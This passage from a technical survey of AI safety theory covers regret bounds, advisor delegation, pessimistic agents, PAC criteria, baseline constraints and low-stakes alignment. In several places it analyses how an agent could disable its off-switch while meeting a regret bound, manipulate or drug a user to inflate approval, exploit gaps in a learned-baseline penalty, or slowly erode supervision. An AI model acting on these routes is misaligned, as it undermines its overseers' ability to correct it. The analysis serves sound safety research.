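The theorem does not limit the expected number of delegations, because it does not rule out that an agent will ask for help forever once it has discarded the true hypothesis. In the numerical example, this possibility accounts for half of the 0.02, and allowing for more delegations does not reduce that half.

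### Pessimism and precedent

Ten hypotheses are very few compared with AIXI's class of all computable environments. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) can start with a class as broad as AIXI's and a similarly broad class of policies that its advisor might follow. Cohen and Hutter assume only that the true environment and the advisor's true policy belong to these classes. In exchange, they don't guarantee any rate of learning.

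The pessimistic agent considers the environments it currently finds most probable, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across those environments. The Bayes-optimal agent in the earlier sections pressed the irrevocable button despite a 16% chance of ruin, but a pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 waits until that chance is below 5%.

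A purely pessimistic agent might never try anything new, so it also needs a rule for when to ask for help. At each step, it samples an environment and an advisor policy from its beliefs and calculates the value the advisor would achieve. It lets the advisor act if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's expected utility from its current position eventually at least matches the advisor's, and the chance of asking for help goes to zero. Like asymptotic optimality, this comparison ignores losses from earlier mistakes, so protection against traps requires a separate theorem.

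That theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, such as a chemical leak. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time without the advisor choosing the action is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true environment. The number c is the prior weight of a copy of that environment, divided by w. In this copy, reward drops to 0 forever once the event happens. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or be able to recognise it, as long as some program could detect it within the computing limits of the agent's hypotheses.

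The proof uses the same kind of hypothesis that kept AIXI at the charging station under a dogmatic prior. Until the event happens, no evidence can distinguish the copy from the true environment. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always includes the copy among the environments it considers, so causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or asks for help.

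This can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the risk to 1% requires setting 1 − β to 10⁻¹¹. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the advisor act for a long time first, so that the agent already assigns a high probability to the true environment when it starts acting on its own. If this raises w to one half, 1 − β can be 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The theorem applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to do something beneficial, unless the advisor takes the decisive action. The agent can still improve on the advisor in familiar situations. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the advisor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, however close β is to 1.

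### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Both of these agents must track probabilities over whole environments, which becomes intractable when the class is rich. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, rely on the similarity between situations instead. At each step, their agent sees a situation and takes an action that has some chance of avoiding catastrophe. The product of these chances is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the advisor's probability minus the agent's, and the aim is for this total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the run gets longer.

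The agent never observes these probabilities, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It learns by asking what the advisor would do in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent reuses the advisor's action from a similar situation, that action is nearly as safe as the right one. The two actions' chances of avoiding catastrophe differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the situations. With L = 1, an action borrowed from a situation 0.001 away adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

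This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues construct a problem in which every situation is a number between 0 and 1. The range is divided into equal sections, each with its own correct action, and a mistake is most dangerous in the middle of a section. With 10,000 sections and L = 1, a mistake causes a catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions learns about at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the advisor would certainly have avoided it. In general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks goes to 0, its worst-case regret goes to 1.

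The agent can do better if it knows that the advisor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class, such as rules of the form "open the valve when the pressure exceeds some threshold". Two standard measures of a class's simplicity are its VC dimension and its Littlestone dimension. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also not be too concentrated. The agent asks for help at random times and uses the answers to weigh the policies in the class against each other. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every recorded one in which the advisor took the action the agent now proposes.

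The 2024 paper covers only avoiding catastrophe and does not show whether an agent could also earn high rewards. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can do both in MDPs with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. They know of only two earlier regret bounds for earning reward with outside help in environments with traps. One is Kosoy's, and both assume finitely many states.

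To see how the proof works, suppose that a single number describes each state and the run lasts 100 million steps. Up to constants and logarithms, the agent asks about a million questions and disagrees with the advisor on about 100 steps. On each of those steps, the advisor has already taken the agent's action in a state at most 0.0001 away, so the mistake adds at most about 0.0001 to the risk of leaving the advisor's course for good. The total risk is therefore at most about 0.01, and even if the agent loses all its reward by leaving that course, its expected loss is at most about 1% of what the advisor would earn.

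The number of steps needed to guarantee a regret of 0.01 per step rises from about 10¹² when two numbers describe the state to about 10⁴⁴ when ten do, because the agent has to ask questions throughout the space of possible states. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but they suggest that giving the agent data in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

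The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations. An X-ray showing a 3 mm spot is usually similar to one showing a 3.1 mm spot, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would mislead the agent. The agent starts without knowledge of its environment, but somebody has to supply the distance measure and the class of advisor policies, and both contain prior knowledge.

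### Measured against the best policy or against the advisor

In the 2025 paper, regret is the advisor's expected total reward minus the agent's, from the same starting state. If the advisor enters a trap, the agent can do the same and incur no regret. Plaut and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their bound is trivial when the advisor is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. They suggested that people should perhaps avoid an application if no almost perfectly safe advisor exists for it.

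Kosoy measures regret against the best policy, so her agent can eventually do far better than its advisor. Her assumption about the advisor is stricter in one way. An advisor that always plays the second-best slot machine isn't ε-sane, because it never plays the best one. Such an advisor may satisfy the assumptions of the 2025 paper, but then the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the second-best machine.

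The table leaves out constants and logarithms. T is the number of steps in the run, not the length of Kosoy's intervals, and n is how many numbers describe a situation.

| Work | Main assumptions | Performance | Requests for help | Safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list of finite MDPs, each with an ε-sane advisor | Regret per step of order (1−γ)^(1/4) against the best policy | Order (1−γ)^(−1/4) in total, with high probability | Low regret in environments with traps |
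| Cohen and Hutter | Countable classes that contain the true environment and advisor policy | At least the advisor's in the limit, with no rate | Probability goes to 0, with no rate | The agent probably never causes an unprecedented event by itself |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Local generalization and a simple class of advisor policies | Covers survival only | Order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Total added risk of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) compared with the advisor |
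| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same, in an MDP with possibly infinitely many states | Regret per step of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) against the advisor | Order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Low regret against the advisor in environments with traps |

With n = 1, the 2025 bound on regret shrinks at the same rate as Kosoy's, but the agent asks for help much more often. The formulas in the table give about a million questions over 100 million steps, compared with about 100 delegations for Kosoy's agent. Kosoy's agent needs less help because it starts with a finite list of hypotheses and only has to identify one, while the other agent has to learn which regions of an unfamiliar space are safe.

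### Who could be the advisor

Kosoy's theorem holds even if the advisor is inefficient, but only if it never enters a trap. If a real advisor entered a trap once in a million decisions, the 8 × 10⁸ delegations in the numerical example would include about 800 such mistakes, and a single one is enough for disaster. Keeping the total risk below 1% would require an error rate below about one in 80 billion.

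Including the advisor's fallibility in the hypotheses would make things worse, because the algorithm treats an action as safe if the advisor has any chance of taking it. A one-in-a-million slip would make a fatal action look safe. In 2018 Kosoy proposed limiting how far the agent's behaviour may depart from the advisor's. For example, if the agent were never more than 100 times as likely as the advisor to take any given course of action, its risk of falling into a trap would be at most 100 times the advisor's, so the limit helps only if the advisor's risk is very low.

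The advisor is also unlikely to know where all the traps are. Kosoy finds it more realistic to assume that the advisor avoids actions that look like traps given its beliefs. A caretaker who has good reason to trust the lift then counts as sane even if the lift collapses. But this assumption treats the caretaker's ignorance as chance, which has the drawback described in the previous section, because the comparator has to lack the same information. It also requires a theorem for environments that the agent can only partly observe, which the 2019 result doesn't cover.

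The advisor only has to act in the agent's place, not inspect its plans. This avoids a weakness of having a person watch the agent and intervene. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

However, an agent that outperforms its advisor will reach situations that the advisor wouldn't have reached alone. Suppose the best plan has 20 steps, and the advisor takes the right next step in each state with probability 0.2. Acting alone, the advisor would complete the plan about once in 95 trillion attempts. Kosoy's agent can learn the whole plan, because her theorem requires only that the advisor have a reasonable chance of taking the right action in each state. But the advisor then has to act sensibly at step 15, which it would almost never have reached alone.

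Taylor raised this problem with Kosoy in 2018, asking how an advisor could avoid catastrophic actions without understanding much of the agent's reasoning, including its model of the world. Kosoy agreed that people might act sanely when left alone but not when they take over from an AI. Even if the agent acts exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor doesn't see the reasoning behind its actions and so may be unable to continue the plan.

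Kosoy's answer was to have the advisor keep a written "diary" of reasoning, which the agent continues when it is in control. The diary is part of the environment, so writing in it is an action like any other, which the agent learns from the advisor. An advisor who takes over can then read the reasons for the earlier actions. Kosoy would also assume that the diary has no other effects on the world.

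Taylor replied that the diary captured only part of the problem, because the agent also changes the world. If it is building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors can't take over safely. The agent could write the plan in the diary first, but she thought this amounted to requiring transparent reasoning. Kosoy accepted the comparison and said the advantage was that nobody would need a separate technique to add transparency. An advisor wouldn't build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so an agent that learns from the advisor wouldn't either.

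This moves the difficulty from judging actions to judging explanations. A person who doesn't understand reactors may accept a convincing explanation that contains a fatal error. When discussing how an AI might propose changes to itself, Kosoy suggests that its explanations will be honest because it draws them from those the advisor might have written. That would limit deliberate manipulation, but an advisor can also write a sincere explanation that is wrong. Kosoy said the diary needed a formal analysis that models the advisor as another learning agent, which the 2019 theorem doesn't provide.

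Kosoy also answered a narrower worry of Taylor's, that the agent could make only short-term predictions because long-term ones are hard to test. She said that the agent could still make long-term predictions in general, but that where a trap makes testing impossible, it has to rely on what it learned from the advisor, and therefore on human judgement.

The advisor must also be ready to act at any step. If the robot acts ten times a second and the caretaker needs a second to respond, the designer could treat each second as one combined action. But ten basic actions give 10¹⁰ possible ten-action sequences. An advisor who takes the right basic action a tenth of the time produces the right sequence about once in 10¹⁰ attempts. In Kosoy's formula, the required horizon then grows about a billionfold, even measured in seconds instead of steps. She called for a better way to schedule the handover.

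Finally, the theorem assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it. Kosoy recognised that this is unrealistic, since the advisor will at least remember having acted. She gives an exception in which the agent and advisor are both programs running under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that outsiders cannot read. With a human advisor, who takes the action can affect safety. People in a corridor may step aside when they see the caretaker steering the robot but not when it drives itself. The robot would then learn from the caretaker that driving fast is safe, although it is safe only while the caretaker is steering.

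## What the bound leaves open while the agent is learning

Suppose the best policy for a delivery robot delivers one parcel at every step, and the robot's regret over a million steps can be at most 1,000 parcels. The robot meets this bound if its expected loss is a thousandth of a parcel at every step. It also meets the bound if it delivers nothing for 1,000 steps in a row and works perfectly the rest of the time. Those 1,000 steps can come at the beginning, when people expect mistakes, or after 900,000 perfect steps, when people have come to rely on the robot.

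A regret bound limits the total loss, but not how the agent spreads that loss over time or over possible outcomes. It also covers only what the utility function measures.

### Spending the budget

Discounting gives late failures little weight. With γ = 0.999 and a bound of 0.01 on normalised regret, a robot that does nothing from the start reaches the bound in about ten steps. But a robot that works perfectly for the first 4,603 steps can then stop for good without exceeding the bound, because all later steps together carry less than 1% of the weight. At one step a minute, that point comes after just over three days, and a longer horizon only delays it.

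Regret is also an expected value. If the best policy has a utility of 1, a robot that always loses 1% of it has a regret of 0.01, and so does a robot that has a 1% chance of losing everything and otherwise works perfectly. The regret of the gambler with two slot machines also combined a certain small loss with a slight risk of a much larger one. If a company runs 1,000 robots that each have a 1% chance of total failure, about ten fail when the failures are independent. If the failures share a cause, there may be a 1% chance that all 1,000 robots fail together, although each robot's regret is the same as when the failures are independent.

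An agent tuned to a long horizon can also do very badly over a short one. With a horizon of 100 million steps and a bound of 0.01, the agent can waste its first million steps. Someone who switches it off after 500,000 steps may get nothing from it.

In ordinary bandit problems, designers who don't know the horizon in advance can restart the algorithm with a horizon that doubles each time. If regret grows like the square root of the horizon, this multiplies the total by at most about 3.4. Restarting doesn't help with permanent mistakes, though. Kosoy's delegating agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold proportional to (1−γ)^(1/4), so the threshold for a horizon of 10,000 steps is ten times the threshold for 100 million. The limit on the probability that the agent discards the true hypothesis and then enters a trap is also ten times higher. A designer who starts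 with the short horizon has already accepted this higher limit by the time the agent switches to the long one.

Finally, two policies with the same utility can differ in everything the utility function omits. If it counts only parcels, a robot that pushes past people leaving the lift can score as well as one that waits for them. A regret bound can also fail to protect things the utility function does count, if they rarely matter. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes doubts that a regret bound can indirectly stop an agent from taking control of its off-switch. Suppose people need the switch in one run out of 200, and a run in which the robot ignores it scores 0 instead of 1. Disabling the switch then adds only 0.005 to the robot's regret, so the robot can disable it in every run and still meet a bound of 0.01.

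### A 5% chance that a catastrophe is good

In Jessica Taylor's nuclear-war example, an agent using Thompson sampling gives a 5% chance to war being beneficial, so it has a 5% chance of starting one at each draw. If the 5% never changes, the agent is more likely than not to have started a war after 14 draws, and the chance rises to 99% after 90 draws.

Kosoy had pointed out that such an agent doesn't learn purely by trial and error, because it never needs to test what its beliefs already rule out. Taylor agreed, but only for things the agent knows for certain. Kosoy then replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or greatly reduce its probability. The agent's initial policy suits the more likely hypothesis, that war is bad, so following that policy loses value much faster if the pro-war hypothesis is true. Once the agent discards that hypothesis, it follows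 the policy of not starting a war.

This doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. If the two hypotheses differ only about the consequences of war, they predict the same observations while there is peace, so the 5% probability doesn't change until then. With a threshold of 1%, Kosoy's 2019 algorithm wouldn't discard the hypothesis either, so it would have to rely on the advisor.

Kosoy's reply therefore needs a rule that discards hypotheses based on the value lost under them, not on evidence. She later sketched one, an "optimistic" prior that gives more weight to hypotheses under which the agent's policy has low regret. The policy also depends on the prior, so the two have to be found together. For example, such a rule might multiply each hypothesis's weight by exp(−10 × regret).

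If peace would yield only half the attainable utility under the pro-war hypothesis, the rule reduces the hypothesis's probability from 5% to about 0.04%. At that probability, an agent that makes 1,000 draws still has about a 30% chance of starting a war. If peace would yield 95% of the attainable utility, the probability falls only to about 3%. The rule therefore reduces the probability least when the supposed benefit of war is small, but a Thompson sampling agent that draws the hypothesis starts the war however small the benefit is.

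The rule can also make the agent disregard warnings. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a profitable activity will ruin everything. The activity has a utility of 1 if it is harmless and 0 otherwise, while stopping has a utility of 0.9 either way. Continuing has an expected utility of 0.95, so the agent continues. If the danger is real, the agent's regret is 0.9, so the rule cuts the probability of danger from 5% to less than one in 100,000, although the agent has seen no evidence that the activity is safe. Taylor called Kosoy's proposal a hack because it assumes that the world is favourable in general instead of using what we know about how the world works.

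Taylor's objection applies more to Thompson sampling than to regret bounds. An agent that almost certainly starts a war has regret close to 1 in the world where war is catastrophic, so it violates any useful bound that covers that world. A bound of 0.01 would limit the chance of war there to about 1%.

But a bound that covers both worlds equally can also encourage recklessness. Suppose again that peace forgoes half the utility if war is beneficial, and that war loses everything if it is catastrophic. If the agent starts a war with probability p, its regret is 0.5 × (1 − p) if war is beneficial and p if it is catastrophic. The lowest regret it can guarantee in both worlds is one third, which requires starting a war with probability one third. This result doesn't depend on the 5%, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs would never start a war.

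### Succeeding at the first attempt

In 2018 Kosoy complained that most known regret bounds have a "trial and error" form. They guarantee good performance only after a period many times longer than the environment takes to reset or, if there are no resets, many times longer than its mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting situation to stop mattering.

For example, if an agent's expected number of failures in n attempts is at most 10 × √n, the bound allows all of the first 100 attempts to fail. That period lasts a little over three months if each attempt takes a day, and a century if each attempt is an annual harvest. The bound guarantees nothing about a task that can be attempted only once, such as landing the only spacecraft of its kind.

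Kosoy thinks an agent with a model of its environment should be able to extrapolate without waiting to see a full cycle of the environment's responses. She expects a superintelligent AI to accomplish some decisive tasks at the first attempt. People sometimes do this too. The first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded, with no earlier failed attempts to learn from. The engineers had tested the parts separately and understood the physics that connected them.

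She proposes to solve this by proving regret bounds for environments with a hierarchical structure, and she describes three kinds. In a temporal hierarchy, some processes are much faster than others. A robot planning for the next year can assume the queue at the lift has its usual distribution of lengths, because the queue changes within minutes. A spatial hierarchy separates small-scale processes from large-scale ones. In an informational hierarchy, the agent first learns what kind of environment it is in, such as an office building, and then learns the details.

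This was still a research direction five years later. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a formal language for building large environments from parts that don't interact and from processes on different timescales. An optimal policy for such an environment can be computed in time polynomial in the length of its description. The paper lists proving regret bounds for an agent that has to learn the environment as further work.

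### Counting bad episodes

Learning theorists have stricter criteria than expected regret. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, compare several of them for agents that learn in episodes that each start afresh. In their example, a system chooses drug treatments, and each patient is an episode. They want to distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects, but an optimal regret bound still allows the system to give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

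Let Δ_k be the best policy's expected reward in an episode minus the expected reward of the policy the agent uses in episode k. Suppose rewards are scaled so that this gap is at most 1. The regret after T episodes, R(T), is the sum of the first T gaps. R(T) is random because the agent's policy depends on what the agent has seen.

A high-probability regret bound requires that

P(R(T) > F(T, 1/δ)) ≤ δ

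Here F is the permitted regret and δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it. A high-probability bound gives more information about rare disasters than a bound on the expected regret. If the expected regret over a million episodes is at most 1,000, there can still be a 1% chance of losing 100,000. With a high-probability bound of 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the chance of losing more than 1,000 is at most 1%. However, the bound doesn't limit how much the agent loses in that 1% of cases, and if it loses everything in them, the expected regret is at least 10,000. Dann and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy a high-probability bound and still have expected regret that grows linearly.

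The uniform version requires the bound to hold for all T at once:

P(R(T) > F(T, 1/δ) for some T) ≤ δ

If the regret bound F has to hold after any number of episodes T, we can judge an agent over a shorter run than it was designed for. For example, if F is 10 × √T, the agent can lose at most about 316 in its first 1,000 episodes. But unused regret accumulates, so the longer an agent has performed well, the longer it can then fail without exceeding the bound. After a million perfect episodes, it can fail completely in each of the next 10,000.

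PAC bounds count bad episodes instead of adding up losses. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". If N_ε is the number of episodes in which the gap exceeds ε, a PAC bound requires that

P(N_ε > F(1/ε, 1/δ)) ≤ δ

The limit covers the whole future, so the number of episodes that lose more than the chosen accuracy ε can't keep growing. But it applies only to that ε, so an agent can satisfy it while losing slightly less than ε in every episode forever, and many PAC algorithms do stop learning once they find a policy that is good enough. The limit also treats an episode that loses everything the same as one that loses slightly more than ε.

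Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both a finite PAC bound for small ε and sublinear expected regret on all problems with two slot machines. Suppose the first machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. With ε = 0.05, every play of the second machine counts as a mistake, so an agent with a finite PAC bound must eventually stop playing it, except with a small probability. If the second machine instead pays with probability 0.7, an unlucky start could make it look like the 0.5 machine. The agent would then abandon it and lose 0.1 per play forever. To keep expected regret sublinear, the agent has to keep checking both machines, so it makes infinitely many mistakes when the second machine pays with probability 0.5.

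Allowing a small probability of failure avoids the conflict. Dann and colleagues' Uniform-PAC criterion requires a PAC bound to hold for every ε at once:

P(N_ε > F(1/ε, 1/δ) for some ε > 0) ≤ δ

For example, if F is 100/ε², the agent loses more than half the attainable reward in at most 400 episodes, more than a tenth in at most 10,000, and more than a hundredth in at most a million, however long it runs. For every ε, only finitely many episodes can lose more than ε, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policies converge to optimal ones.

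A Uniform-PAC bound also limits regret. If at most C/ε² episodes have a gap above ε, for every ε, the k-th largest gap can't exceed √(C/k). Adding these limits over T episodes gives total regret of at most about 2√(CT). With C = 1 and a million episodes, this is 2,000. An ordinary PAC bound with the same formula and ε fixed at 0.01 allows about 20,000, because the gap can be as large as 1 in 10,000 episodes and nearly 0.01 in each of the others.

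UCRL2, the optimistic algorithm described earlier, isn't Uniform-PAC. It gives each action an uncertainty bonus that grows with the logarithm of total time and shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. If the agent stops trying an action, the bonus slowly grows until the agent tries that action again, however badly it did before. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses a bonus that depends only on how often the agent has tried an action in a given situation, so the bonus doesn't grow while the action goes untried.

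UBEV's guarantee still allows many bad episodes. With 20 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, up to about 40 million episodes can lose more than a tenth of the maximum reward, ignoring constants and logarithms. Uniform-PAC also doesn't restrict when the bad episodes occur. The 400 worst ones in the example could come first, or all together after a million good ones. The criterion assumes that each episode starts fresh, so it doesn't cover a mistake that damages every later episode.

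### Staying close to a baseline

A designer who wants protection from the first step can compare the agent with something that already works. In a conservative bandit problem, the agent has a baseline action, such as the treatment a hospital currently uses. It can try alternatives only if its total reward never falls too far below what the baseline would have earned. If the baseline earns μ₀ per step on average, the requirement is

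r₁ + r₂ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t for every t

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the agent's rewards, or their expected values in some versions, and α is the share of the baseline's reward that the agent can risk. Suppose the baseline always earns 0.5 and α is 0.1. The agent has to use the baseline nine times before it can try an action that might earn nothing. After those nine steps it has earned 4.5, which is the minimum total the bound allows after ten steps.

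This also limits permanent mistakes. If the tenth action breaks the machine for good, the agent's total stays at 4.5 while the requirement rises to 4.95 at the next step. An agent that must satisfy the requirement at every later step can't take that risk. It needs another way to learn whether an action is fatal, such as asking an advisor.

The requirement also lets good early performance offset a later failure. An agent that follows the baseline for 9,000 steps can earn no reward for the next 1,000 and still satisfy it. A designer can prevent this by applying the requirement to each day separately, but the agent then explores more slowly.

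Safe reinforcement learning often measures safety with a cost separate from the reward. The agent must maximize its reward while keeping its expected cost per episode within a limit c. If J(π_k) is the expected cost of the policy it uses in episode k, its total violation is the sum of max(0, J(π_k) − c) over all episodes. Taking the maximum with zero prevents episodes under the limit from offsetting those over it. A sublinear bound on total violation still lets the agent exceed the limit while it learns. A guarantee of zero constraint violation requires J(π_k) ≤ c in every episode, usually with high probability.

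To achieve this from the first episode, the agent has to start with a policy that is known to be safe. To explore as well, it needs that policy's risk to be below the limit. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of damaging a parcel and the known policy has a 2% chance. The agent can then follow an unknown policy in about 8% of episodes, even if that policy always damages the parcel. As it learns more about the other policies, it can use the safer ones more often. If the known policy already has a 10% chance of damage, the agent can't explore at all without further information.

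An agent with zero violation can still cause accidents. If the limit is a one-in-1,000 chance of injury per episode, the agent can meet it in every episode and still have a 63% chance of injuring somebody within 1,000 episodes. The designer therefore has to consider the length of the whole run when choosing the limit.

An agent can also meet limits on expected reward or cost while harming particular people. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm as an outcome strictly worse than the one a baseline action would have produced. Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. The new treatment might cure everyone the old one would have cured, plus another 10% of patients. Or it might cure 50% of all patients whom the old one would have failed, but fail up to 40% of all patients whom the old one would have cured. The average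 improvement is the same in both cases, and an ordinary trial can't tell them apart because each patient gets only one treatment.

### Doing no worse than the user

Kosoy has proposed a baseline criterion, the "Hippocratic principle", for AI systems that help a person with a task. It requires that the AI not make things worse, in expectation, than if the user handled them alone. She argues that a user who already has an AI that meets this criterion can either run it or keep thinking about other designs, and that running it is at least as good from the user's point of view.

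In her formal version, each hypothesis υ describes both the world and the user, and ζ is the AI's prior over these hypotheses. T is any event at which somebody might stop and compare the results, such as the end of the first day. V_υ(T) is how good the situation is at that moment from the user's point of view. The AI must satisfy

E_{υ∼ζ}[max(0, E_user[V_υ(T)] − E_AI[V_υ(T)])] ≤ ε for every T

The inner expectations are for the case where the user acts alone and the case where the AI acts.

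Because the requirement applies at every T, a good result next year can't make up for a bad first week. V_υ(T) includes the user's prospects as well as the reward so far, so a trap counts as soon as the AI enters it. The maximum with zero also prevents good results under one hypothesis from offsetting bad results under another. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and the AI does 0.2 better than the user under one and 0.1 worse under the other. The AI does better on average, but the left-hand side is 0.05, so it fails the requirement if ε is 0.01.

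Within a hypothesis, good outcomes can still offset bad ones in the expected value. Suppose the user would reach a value of 0.9, and the AI reaches 0.91 with probability 99% but otherwise ends with 0. The AI's expected value is 0.9009, so it satisfies the principle despite a 1% risk of disaster. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the AI's prior, which is used to average over hypotheses.

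An AI that always leaves the decision to the user satisfies the principle perfectly but is useless. Kosoy therefore has the AI maximise the user's expected utility with the principle as a constraint, and she describes a way for it to do better than the user. The user regularly reports how likely the task is to succeed or fail over time if they continue alone. The AI then scores the short courses of action the user might have taken by how optimistic the user would be after each, and picks one at random from the best-scoring fraction.

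The AI might make the user more optimistic without improving anything, for example by drugging or deceiving them, which Kosoy counts as failing the task. Suppose the user correctly reports a 0.1% chance of failure in the next day. If the AI chooses from the best tenth of the user's possible actions, it makes each of them at most ten times as likely, so the risk of such corruption is at most 1%. Over a longer period, the user may expect a 60% chance of failure, and ten times that is over 100%, so it sets no limit. The AI therefore makes one short move, asks for a new report and repeats. But a hundred moves with an independent 1% risk each have a 63% chance of at least one failure, so the AI has to be more cautious if it will make many moves. Kosoy later said that her first version of this protocol wasn't entirely right and offered a better one.

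A commenter objected that chess programs often win with moves that people misjudge, so an AI that seeks the user's approval might avoid the best moves or rely on the user's mistakes. Kosoy answered that the AI could repeatedly reach positions that the user recognises as good but could have reached alone only by luck. This would make it much stronger than the user, though weaker than an unconstrained program. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she mentions the principle as a possibly feasible weak version of corrigibility, which usually means that an AI doesn't resist its designers' attempts to change it.

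A baseline is also hard to enforce when the AI has to learn it. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2025) studies a common method that penalises an agent for behaving very differently from a model of a trusted policy. The paper shows that this constraint is unreliable for an advanced agent if the model is a Bayesian prediction of the trusted policy's actions. In an unfamiliar situation, the model's predictions may be uncertain and give some probability to actions that the trusted policy would never take, so the agent can choose those actions without a large penalty. The paper's experiments on a language model suggest that this problem is plausibly relevant in practice. It proposes replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

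### When temporary failures are harmless

These extra criteria matter much less if no short period of bad behaviour can do serious damage. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, studies this case in *Low Stakes Alignment*, where he calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. People must be able to collect new data and retrain the AI before its mistakes add up to anything irreversible, so AI systems must not be able to quickly corrupt their training or take control of resources.

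Christiano's formal version uses two numbers. The first, ρ, is the most that a single decision can change expected utility, assuming that the AI behaves well afterwards. It includes lasting consequences, so a decision that could lead into a trap makes ρ large. The second, k, is roughly how many decisions the AI makes before it can learn from the latest data. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more than about

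ρ × k × √T

compared with an aligned AI. If a decision can cost at most one dollar, k is 1,000 and T is 100 million, this allows a total loss of about ten million dollars, or ten cents per decision. If a single decision can cost a million dollars, it allows 100,000 dollars per decision.

Christiano argues that a good objective would then be enough. He imagines an AI that makes every decision well, then replaces its decisions one at a time with those of the real AI. Each replacement changes expected utility by the difference between the two decisions, assuming all later decisions are good, so these differences add up to the total loss. Standard online training keeps this sum within the required bound for convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. Neural networks aren't convex, but Christiano expects similar behaviour from them if the aligned model isn't much harder to find than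 an unaligned one, though he doesn't have a proof.

Byrnes describes the rest of Kosoy's problem as low-stakes once delegation has dealt with the traps. This is true only if recoverable mistakes also do little harm compared with everything at stake. Kosoy defines a trap by its effect on long-run value, so an accident that takes ten years to repair isn't a trap if the agent eventually regains everything, even though it is serious for the people who live through those ten years.

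Christiano also warns that low-stakes decisions can add up to great harm if people don't understand them. Suppose each of 10,000 decisions removes one ten-thousandth of people's ability to supervise the AI. Reversing any one decision would make almost no difference, and retraining won't stop the decline if the training objective doesn't measure it. A regret bound limits the combined loss only if the utility function includes people's ability to supervise.

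## When the real world is not among the hypotheses

Most of the regret bounds so far assume that the true environment belongs to the agent's hypothesis class. Learning theorists call a problem realizable when this assumption holds and nonrealizable when it doesn't. An agent that works in the physical world almost always faces a nonrealizable problem, for which an ordinary regret bound guarantees nothing.

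The gambler who tries each of two slot machines 1,000 times and then stays with whichever paid more loses at most about 166 over 100,000 plays, provided that the odds never change. If the casino cuts the better machine's payout from 0.6 to 0 after the first 2,000 plays and leaves the other at 0.5, he has almost certainly settled on the machine that now pays nothing. He never checks the other one again, so he loses about 49,000. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes fixed odds.

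### Why the class leaves out the truth

According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a practical agent can usually include a hypothesis only if it can simulate that hypothesis and find a nearly optimal policy for it. The hypotheses therefore have to be simpler than the agent. The world is more complex than the agent, because it contains the agent as well as people and other machines. Even a crude model of 100 objects, each with ten possible states, has 10¹⁰⁰ states in total.

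AIXI has the same problem despite its unlimited computing power. Its hypothesis class contains only computable environments, and AIXI isn't computable, so a world containing a second AIXI falls outside the class.

Agents of similar power also fall outside one another's hypothesis classes. Suppose Alice and Bob each show a coin in every round. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each assumes the other always shows heads or always shows tails. Alice can do well under both hypotheses by copying Bob's last coin, and Bob can do well by showing the opposite of Alice's last coin. But neither policy always shows the same side, so each player faces an opponent they had ruled out. They could add both policies to the class, but a policy that does well against the larger class may again lie outside it.

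Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) say that finding a general and natural class that contains its own successful learner is still an open problem. The main progress so far relies on "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about agents that use the same device. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that all agents must use the same oracle, so somebody would have to coordinate their designs.

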